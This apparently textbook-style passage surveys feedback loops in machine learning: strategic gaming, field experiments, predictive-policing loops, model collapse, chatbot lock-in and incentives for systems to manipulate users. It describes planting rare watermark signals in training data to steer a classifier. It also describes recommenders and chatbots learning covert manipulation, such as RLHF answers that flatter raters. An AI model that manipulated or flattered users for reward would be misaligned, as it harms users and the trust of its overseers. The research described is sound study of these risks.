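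Bechavod and colleagues proved that repeated retraining of this kind can identify every feature that matters. Their proof uses a simple model in which each feature has a fixed, additive effect on the outcome and each person changes only one feature. The changes must also be real. If pupils raised their grades by cheating, grades would look useless even though studying helps. The university also has to admit some people because of their cars before it can learn that cars are irrelevant.

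A rule that rewards the right thing may still improve nobody if the target is too far away. Suppose the pass mark is 60, passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and each point gained by studying takes 0.1 in effort. An applicant at 45 would have to put in 1.5 of effort for a benefit of 1. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) develops methods for setting targets within people's reach and for classifying people who can both improve and game the system.

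The word "gaming" usually reflects the decision-maker's point of view. By Miller and colleagues' definition, a qualified applicant who pays for coaching to clear a mark of 70 is gaming, even though the coaching only gets the applicant the admission that the college should have granted anyway. Miller and colleagues themselves cite research arguing that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a rule.

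### People who are not perfect optimisers

The two-move game assumes that everyone knows the rule exactly and responds in the best possible way. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, object that this predicts patterns often missing from real data. In the college example with a pass mark of 60, all the applicants from 50 to 59 would move to exactly 60, leaving a spike at the pass mark and nobody in the fifties.

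People seem to respond exactly to a cutoff only when they both know the rule and control the score, as teachers did when they graded New York's high school exit exams. Scores on those exams jumped at the pass marks because teachers adjusted them during grading, and the jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. American credit scores run from 300 to 850, and in 2003 lenders commonly required 620 for their best loans, but the scores in a dataset from that year show no jump at 620. This case is less clear than the exams because lenders also use other information and different cutoffs. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants near a rounding point a reason to post fake reviews, but researchers found no significant jump in ratings at those points.

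The assumption that everyone reacts perfectly also makes conclusions about retraining fragile. Under that assumption, the college can settle on a mark of 70, since retraining gives no reason to change it. Suppose instead that one applicant in ten never reacts. At a mark of 70, the records include some qualified applicants who stayed in the sixties, so retraining lowers the mark to 60. Unqualified applicants then gather at exactly 60, so retraining raises it again, and no mark is stable. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that stable rules cease to exist in this way whenever any fraction of the population, however small, does not react.

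Their alternative, the noisy-response model, assumes that each person responds as well as possible to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The errors are random and average zero. One applicant might aim for 57 and fail, while another aims for 64 and spends 0.4 more than necessary. Nobody spends more than acceptance is worth. The spike at the pass mark spreads out, so a small change in the rule produces only a small change in the data. As a result, stable rules exist again. The most accurate rule is also less strict than under perfect optimisation, which lowers the social burden.

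The noisy-response model still assumes that people are right about the rule on average. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys several other approaches, including one in which people consistently misjudge how much each feature counts and so do more or less than the rule requires. According to Podimata, researchers have not agreed on a standard model of people who know only part of the rule. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how people behave in practice.

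### Evidence from the field

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) tested how 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi adapted when an app judged them by their phone use. Lenders in Kenya already used apps that turn phone habits into credit scores, and about 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it inferred about them.

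In some weeks the app offered a payment for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings per text sent. Björkegren and colleagues used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Outgoing texts were about 17 times easier to change than outgoing calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th.

In other weeks the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that the user had a high income. Some participants faced a standard rule, fitted to phone use from weeks without such rewards. Others faced a "strategy-robust" rule that took the costs of gaming into account. The robust method assumes that

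behaviour under the rule = usual behaviour + (weight in the rule / cost of change)

and chooses the weights that predict best after this shift. People with high incomes sent fewer texts, so the standard rule deducted 0.395 US cents per text. With a cost of 0.035, the formula predicts that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, which predicts a drop of about 3. For calls, which were harder to change, the two rules had similar weights.

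The researchers also varied whether participants could see the rule. The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) across rules for income, intelligence and phone activity:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before any incentive to game | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Rewards offered, rule secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Rewards offered, rule disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, but replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one would raise error by only 8%. This matters because companies often defend secrecy by arguing that openness would ruin their systems' accuracy. Secrecy is also unreliable, as Hardt and colleagues point out, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from decisions.

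The experiment is better evidence about the relative effects of gaming than about real credit scores. Average payments were only about $3, less than the typical error. The three-feature rule for income explained under 2% of the variation in income even before anyone had a reason to game it. Each cell for the rules with rewards is based on only 216 to 252 person-weeks of data.

Participants responded clearly to payments for single behaviours, but it is much less certain how they responded to the income rule. When they could not see the rule, they seemed to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded. When they could see it, their behaviour moved in the rewarded direction, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. If participants did guess wrong when the rule was hidden, that would count against the assumption that people's errors average out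 to zero.

Adaptation can be expensive in public programmes. Björkegren and colleagues cite research by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover on Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide who qualified for social programmes. After local officials learned the scoring rule, manipulation of the scores amounted to 7% of the National Health and Social Security budget. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of people hiding their possessions and of families borrowing and lending children. A study in Indonesia found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. Hiding a television changes a family's score but not its poverty, so this is gaming in Miller and colleagues' sense.

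Firms also adapt to rankings. They spend many millions of dollars a year on search engine optimisation, adjusting their websites to appear higher in search results. Some of this effort may make a site more useful, but some only raises its ranking.

### Adapting to be understood

Some people adapt to a system to help it judge them accurately, rather than to get a more favourable verdict than they deserve. In the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, people wanted the system to learn their tastes correctly. The researchers told a random half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the music people in general like.

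Participants who expected recommendations pressed "like" or "dislike" 3.6 more times in a five-minute session and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the system faster. The effect on likes and dislikes was larger among people who often used music services (4.7 extra presses) than among the others (1.5). Participants who expected recommendations also clicked more on controls that the instructions never mentioned, such as pause, which suggests that they were not only trying to please the researchers.

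Many participants came with their own theories about algorithms. Those who read that the system mainly tracked listening time pressed "like" or "dislike" 3.0 fewer times than those who read nothing about how it worked, which suggests that people assume by default that these buttons matter. In a survey afterwards, some described browsing in private mode or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

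### Acting together

One listener's likes have little effect on a model trained on data from millions of people, but a group that coordinates can have a much larger effect. Researchers call such coordination algorithmic collective action. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places it in a tradition that includes data strikes, in which users withhold their data to pressure a company.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy of planting a signal. Suppose a video service trains a model to sort clips into categories, using labels that the clips' makers supply. A group of makers adds a faint watermark to all its clips and labels each one "documentary". The group succeeds if the model then classifies a clip with the watermark as a documentary, whatever the clip contains.

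Let α be the group's share of the training data, and let ξ be the share of ordinary clips that would carry such a watermark anyway. If the service fits its data as well as possible, then

probability of success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

With α = 0.01 and ξ = 0.001, the probability is at least about 0.90. In a set of 100,000 clips, the group supplies 1,000, all with the watermark and the chosen label. Of the other 99,000, only 99 carry the watermark. The model gives clips that look alike their majority label, so the other clips can override the chosen label only where they match or outnumber the group's. The 99 watermarked clips can do this for at most 99 of the group's 1,000, or 9.9%, which leaves at least 90.1% with the chosen label.

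The bound depends on how large the group is relative to how common its signal already is. If the group supplied only 0.1% of the clips, the bound would fall almost to zero, but also choosing a watermark ten times rarer would bring it back to about 0.90. Hidden signals this rare are thought to be easy to find, for example in small changes to images or to the syntax of a text. Members don't even need to be able to change labels. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) describes a version in which they add the signal only to items that already have the target label and keep it off everything else.

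*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the analysis to several groups that each plant a signal in the same training data. Two groups weaken each other's effect if they attach different labels to similar watermarks, but can help each other if they choose the same label. According to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), planting a signal is also harder when similar items from people outside the group usually carry a different label. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* shows that a group can estimate this difficulty before it acts by examining its members' unedited data.

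The bound covers only what the model predicts, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that it leaves out results such as money, which the members presumably care about more. It also assumes that the group cooperates, but a maker who joins late can copy the watermark and benefit without having helped to plant it. *Crowding Out The Noise* traces this free-rider problem back to twentieth-century research on collective action. The mathematics is the same whatever the group wants, so a strategy that wins more viewers for underpaid video makers would work equally well for spammers.

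## Systems that learn from data they helped to produce

A system can distort its own data even when its predictions don't change the outcomes, because its decisions also determine which outcomes are recorded. A lender sees repayment records only for people it lends to, and an employer sees job performance only for people it hires. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that directs police patrols.

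### Patrols and the crimes they record

Predictive policing software predicts crime from records of past incidents. Residents report some of these incidents, and officers discover others on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they go, so the records reflect patrol routes as well as crime.

Ensign and colleagues model a district with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B, as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

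Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B 52% of the time. But B's share of the new balls also depends on how often the officer goes there. If 60% of the balls are already black, the expected black share of new balls is

0.6 × 0.11 / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 62%

When the urn is 90% black, an average of 90.8% of new balls are black. The average share of black among new balls is always higher than the share in the urn, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives all the patrols. If the two crime rates are equal, the split settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the luck of early draws, so the system never learns that the rates are equal.

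The area with the higher rate can take a very long time to receive nearly all the patrols. With rates of 10% in area A and 11% in area B, and equal numbers of balls at the start, A's count would typically have to grow about three billion-fold before B received 90% of the patrols. Larger differences between the rates and faster removal of old balls speed this up. In a simulation based on data from Oakland, California, the urn started with balls representing 609 incidents in one area and 379 in another, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round. Estimated drug use implied that the first area should receive 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

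Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive regardless of where the officer is sent. If reports and discoveries count equally, the urn formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols in the long run, which is much closer to the correct share. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

### Weighting records by the chance of observation

The remedy is to weight each discovery by one divided by the chance that an officer was there to make it. Suppose the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B, and discovers a crime on one day in ten in both. The raw records contain nine crimes in A and one in B. After weighting, A has 9 / 0.9 = 10 and B has 1 / 0.1 = 10, so the records correctly show equal rates.

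Ensign and colleagues use a version of the correction that discards some records instead of weighting them. When an officer discovers a crime, the system draws a second ball and adds the record only if that ball is the other colour. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system keeps 10% of the crimes officers discover in A and 90% of those they discover in B. Crimes reported by residents don't need this correction.

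The researchers also tested this filter on PredPol, a commercial system that treats crimes like earthquakes followed by aftershocks, changing only its input data. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the unmodified system's patrol shares fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct level. With the filter, they stayed near that level but were still noisy.

Weighting corrects for how often officers visit each neighbourhood, but not for differences in the share of offences they record. If two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate but officers record twice the share of offences in one, the weighted data will still show twice as much crime there. The correction also fails for places that officers never visit. The urn model holds crime rates fixed, so it leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols.

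### Recommenders and their own clicks

A recommender similarly collects little data on clips it does not show viewers, since they seldom click on those clips. Its log can make viewers look more alike than they are, and a recommender trained on that log can then lead them to watch more of the same things.

Suppose 100 viewers each choose one clip an evening, and 60 prefer cooking while 40 prefer chess. If both clips are equally easy to find, two choices picked at random match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. The service fits a single ranking to everyone's clicks and puts cooking first, and ten chess fans click on cooking because it is listed first. The log now has 70 clicks on cooking and 30 on chess, and the chance of a match rises to 58%. After retraining, cooking takes up more of the page and ten more chess fans click on it, which raises the chance to 68% even though nobody's taste has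 changed.

Personal rankings reduce the effect but do not remove it, because the log now records 20 chess fans as people who choose cooking. Here too, the service can weight each click to correct for the chance that the user saw the clip. If a clip in second place gets 24 clicks for every 43 it would get in first, as in the search experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the service should count each second-place click as 43 / 24 ≈ 1.8 first-place clicks. It can estimate these weights by showing some clips in random order.

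Simulations easily reproduce this kind of loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites four simulations from 2020 to 2022 as evidence that recommenders can entrench users' preferences or opinions. But simulations, like the cooking example, depend on assumptions about how people respond to what they see, so they can show that a loop is possible but not how strong it is on a real service.

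The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues list experiments and observational studies that found echo chambers, others that did not, and systematic reviews that reached no definite conclusion. Several of these concern political opinions rather than what people watch for entertainment. In the Netflix experiment, the number of distinct titles played rose slightly, which does not look like narrowing, but the "diversity paradox" means that those viewers could still have become more like one another.

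In Hardt's stable-signal model, retraining can eventually rank clips by quality even when placement drives most clicks. But a single ranking by quality would still steer everyone towards the same clips.

### Models trained on generated output

Generative models, which produce text, images or other data, can supply training data directly. People post the output online, and developers collect it with other online data to train new models. Developers also generate training data on purpose to meet growing demand, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains.

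A bell curve is about the simplest generative model. To fit one to 100 measurements, such as people's heights, we calculate their mean and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. We can then draw 100 new values from the curve, fit a new curve to those values alone, and repeat. The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is 1% too small on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs with large variances pull up this average, so most runs end lower, with a median of about 13%.

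Rare values disappear first. At the start, about 1 value in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean does not change, only about 1 in 1,000 lies that far from the mean.

Multiplying each fitted variance by 100/99 removes the 1% bias, so the average variance over many runs stays constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance in any single run still eventually shrinks to zero. Meanwhile, the mean drifts away from its true value.

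They called this degeneration "model collapse". In early collapse a model loses rare cases, and in late collapse its output barely resembles the original data. The main cause is that each sample is finite. If a word makes up 1 in 200 of the data, a sample of 100 words has a 61% chance of missing it, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover the word.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained the first version on real text and each later one on text its predecessor had generated. Later versions predicted real text less well and produced more of the text the first version was likely to produce, but also some text it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

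### Keeping the original data

The paper appeared in *Nature* and caused wide alarm, but its main results depended on throwing data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that generated data normally accumulate alongside older data. They compared the two cases in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. Each round adds the same amount of noise, and the table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error:

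| Training data | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest generated data | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Only the latest generated data, in growing amounts | 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| Original data and all generated data | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

When data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up a fraction 1/i of the training data at that point, so its noise moves the fitted line by only 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The middle row shows that a larger training set is not enough if the original data are missing.

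Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained on simple children's stories. Error rose from round to round when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the earlier stories were kept as well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested whether repeated training preserves its starting data, not whether it preserves human writing. In image models, error rose slowly even when the earlier data was kept, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

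### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement is over how to define model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. They describe a model of faces whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth in error, and cited the same chart as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

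Under a stricter definition, a model has collapsed if more data no longer make it better. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop this improvement. The error can stop shrinking without growing indefinitely. If one row in every 1,000 comes from a model that overestimates watch time by 10 minutes, the average prediction stays 0.01 minutes too high however much data the developer adds in these proportions. The practical damage therefore depends on how wrong the generated data are, as well as on their share.

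*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that other models collapse severely even when data accumulates.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect ordinary training on web data to cause a catastrophic rise in error, because developers keep old data, add new data and filter out poor material. They do expect models to lose rare data, though they don't know how much or how fast, and warn that minority groups could bear much of the harm. Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so this is not an independent assessment. Still, the forecast fits the experiments on both sides, in which keeping real data prevented the worst failures but the image models lost unusual details anyway.

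Fresh data help too, but old errors can persist for a long time if the developer keeps all earlier data. Hardt analyses language models with unlimited samples, which removes the sampling noise behind the bell-curve example. If each new training set is 10% fresh real data and 90% output from the latest model, the first model's error shrinks by 10% per round, and 22 rounds remove 90% of it. If the developer instead keeps all earlier data and only 10% of each addition is real, the error after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^−0.1, and removing 90% of it would take billions of rounds. A developer may therefore want to keep the original human data but remove old generated data.

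That requires telling synthetic data from real data. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier experiments on collapse in images, code and text offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection contains synthetic data. Most of this research also follows a single line of models. But developers who train models on web data also train them on the output of other companies' models, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects.

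### How people can amplify a bias

People add another step to the loop by choosing which generated text to publish, repeat or believe. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that this social loop can change a community's language even if nobody retrains a model.

Qiu and colleagues cite experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) on how a bias can grow as it passes between people and software. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and their answers were slightly biased. An algorithm trained on those answers was more biased, and people who then interacted with it became more biased themselves.

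Ordinary training can cause the first increase in bias. If people call an ambiguous picture sad 55% of the time, a model that always gives the likeliest answer will call every such picture sad. A model that reported "55% sad" would pass on the bias without increasing it. The second increase depends on how much people trust the model. Qiu and colleagues caution that laboratory tasks such as sorting images into two classes do not represent everyday use.

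### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues propose that chatbots could cause "lock-in", in which a whole population converges on false beliefs that later evidence cannot easily correct. In their mathematical model, many users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user takes repeated noisy measurements and also consults a chatbot that combines all the users' beliefs into one answer. Users treat this answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then learns from their inflated confidence.

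The outcome depends on one product:

number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot

A trust of 1 means giving another's belief the same weight as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if the product is at most 1, but not if it is greater. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Each pass through the loop then multiplies existing confidence by four, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Errors in the early measurements soon outweigh everything that users learn later.

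This threshold looks easy to cross only if trust in each person stays the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this trust usually falls, since a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot gave each of the 100 users a weight of 0.01, the product would exceed 1 only if users trusted the chatbot more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the chatbot gains from sources other than its users.

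The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing users and another copy playing an expert. The expert's opinions came entirely from the users. On four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the users' views converged near one end of the scale or the other. But the researchers had instructed the simulated users to consult the expert, told them how much to trust it, and given them no new evidence from elsewhere. The result shows that such deference can produce this convergence, but it doesn't measure how much real people defer.

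Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that real people had with ChatGPT through a website offering free access. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Some other measures gave less clear results.

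Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced diversity, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). New versions also differ in ability and style, so a change on the switching date might not come from training on users' opinions. People may have started using the chatbot for different tasks. A loss of diversity also does not show that anyone's beliefs became false or hard to change.

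Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments. Chatbot companies could run these on their own users. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, much as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with search results.

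## When training rewards a system for changing its users

A feedback loop can change people's tastes and opinions as a side effect, but training can also reward a system for steering them. This happens if users yield more reward after they change and the training method can detect the difference in reward.

Suppose a video service uses reinforcement learning, with minutes watched over a month as the reward. The system happens to recommend the first episodes of a long series to some viewers, who feel they have to finish it and watch more for the rest of the month. Training then makes the system recommend such series to everyone more often. The engineers need not intend this or know why it works. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which viewers keep watching because of the time they have already put in.

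Language models can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitation, since the novels and web pages in their training text contain plenty of it. Companies have had to rank angry posts and clickbait lower, which suggests that their recommender systems had learned to favour them. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that social networks and simple demand probably explain part of why such posts spread.

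### What counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions of manipulation by four elements:

- Incentive: the system can get more reward in training by changing people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or feelings.
- Intent: the system can be understood as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not require consciousness. One possible test is to alter how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence.
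- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

The cases below show how much depends on which elements a definition includes.

| | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program plans the order of maths exercises to raise pupils' test scores | yes | yes | partly | no |
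| An app plans reminders to make its user exercise, as she asked | yes | yes | no | no |
| A recommender trying clips at random once upsets a viewer, who watches for longer | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A recommender regularly makes viewers anxious because they then watch for longer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A definition based on incentive alone would classify all four cases as manipulation, along with any system that had such an incentive but never acted on it. Some researchers take the cautious view that all intentional influence is manipulative. This excludes the random accident but still includes the maths program, which would be useless if it did not change what pupils believe.

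Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. In Carroll and colleagues' account, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as requiring both hidden steering and an objective that the user cannot see. It is difficult to decide what people have to be unaware of for influence to count as covert. Few viewers know how a recommender works, so almost any recommendation could qualify. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which examines the law's wording on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

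Harm is just as hard to define. When a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, registrations rise sharply, largely because people seldom change a default. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm. Any measure of harm also needs a baseline, because people's beliefs and tastes change even without a system's influence.

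Manipulation does not require lies. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can describe real recent crashes. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat deception, which aims to create a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

A system may have an incentive to change its users but never learn to act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. For example, a recommender trained only on the next click gets no credit for making later clicks easier to predict. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner would act on it, given enough capacity and training.

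Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner that adjusts its predictions using only the current round never finds this gain, because within one round, moving the second prediction away from zero only increases the error.

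The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises its score by half a point in the current round and lowers its score by a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The test is for learners that are meant to ignore their effect on the future, so they pass by defecting.

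Ordinary learners passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second training process that selects among the results of the first. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast they learn. If one learner's second prediction happens to be above 0.5, its errors are smaller by the end of the interval, so the outer loop copies it. With large populations, learners often failed the tests, although each one still trained on a single round at a time.

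An outer loop can reveal the incentive because it evaluates learners over a longer period. But population-based training revealed it even with intervals of one round. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which makes cooperation look more rewarding than it is. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed in three of five runs with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, apparently for the same reason.

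Another experiment simulated a news recommender. The simulation was built so that showing users a type of article raised their interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. This suggests that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive to change users.

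The proposed fix is "context swapping", which repeatedly moves learners between copies of the environment. If a learner makes an environment easier to predict, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Context swapping brought results on both tests close to normal, although in one setting with few learners and short intervals, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work for the simulated recommender.

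On a real service, engineers who keep whichever version scores best act as an outer loop. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this repeated retraining and tuning could favour long-term manipulation, even if each version learns only to make short-term predictions. Tests by Krueger and colleagues show that this is possible, but not how often it happens, because the researchers built in the opportunity to gain from changing users.

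### Whose values count

Even a company that cared only about its users' welfare would have to decide which of their values to serve, if its system could change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose a model of this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Their Dynamic Reward model has a family of reward functions:

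R_v(s, a, s′), where the next situation s′ and the next values v′ both depend on s, v and a

Here v stands for the person's current values, along with any beliefs and moods that affect their judgement. The system's action can therefore change both the situation and the standard the person uses to judge it.

Suppose a service shows a reader one article a day for 100 days. At first she values calm articles at 5 and angry ones at 2. After 30 days of angry articles, she values angry ones at 8 and calm ones still at 5.

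| Total score | Only calm articles | Only angry articles |
|---|---|---|
| By her earlier values | 500 | 200 |
| By her later values | 500 | 800 |
| By her values on each day | 500 | 620 |

The last figure is 30 × 2 + 70 × 8 = 620. The calm articles are better than the angry ones by her earlier values but worse by her later values. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by all the values the person could come to have.

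Recommenders that use reinforcement learning usually score each day by the user's reaction on that day, so such a system would choose the angry articles. This choice depends on the horizon, which is the length of time over which the system adds up rewards. The two policies tie at 300 over 60 days, and the angry articles score higher over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple cases with two sets of values and an irreversible change. If people give higher scores on average after the change, training with a long enough horizon always rewards the system for causing it.

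Shortening the horizon reduces this problem but can create others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses users' trust later, so training with a short horizon does not penalize it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

If we replace calm articles with video games and angry ones with mathematics, the same numbers describe a pupil who learns to enjoy mathematics. It then seems less obvious that the earlier values should count. Carroll and colleagues make this point with their own examples and conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not show which influence is acceptable.

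### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for a system when people's values change. Some require a baseline for what would happen if the system did nothing. In the table, the baseline for the reader is a plain list of calm articles, which does not change her values.

| Objective | Values that count | Choice for the reader | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
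| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Angry | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Angry | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Calm | Can hold people to values they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Calm | Does not help people develop better values than these, and still allows some harmful influence |
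| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Calm | Can leave the system with almost nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, for the next step only | Calm | Allows clickbait and rules out useful planning |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push people away from these values |
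| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Calm | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward resembles how chatbots are usually trained on human feedback, where people rate an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters them or hides a problem can get a better rating by affecting their judgement.

Initial reward looks safer, but its safety depends on when the service measures people's values. If the service first measures the reader's values after she has come to prefer angry articles, it will keep showing her those. Measuring again later would not help, because she would give the same answer.

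Initial reward can also lead a system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial values would urge him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however miserable he was. The same example shows how natural shifts reward and privileged reward can fail.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every set of values the person could come to have. It then picks an allowed policy that no other allowed policy can beat under one set of values without scoring lower under another. For the reader, any policy that includes angry articles scores below 500 under her earlier values, so the service can only copy the plain list. But this result depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction meant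 showing her no news, worth 0 to her, even showing her only angry articles would be allowed.

These examples are very small, and the model assumes that the system knows people's possible values and how they change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the choice is hard even with full knowledge. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

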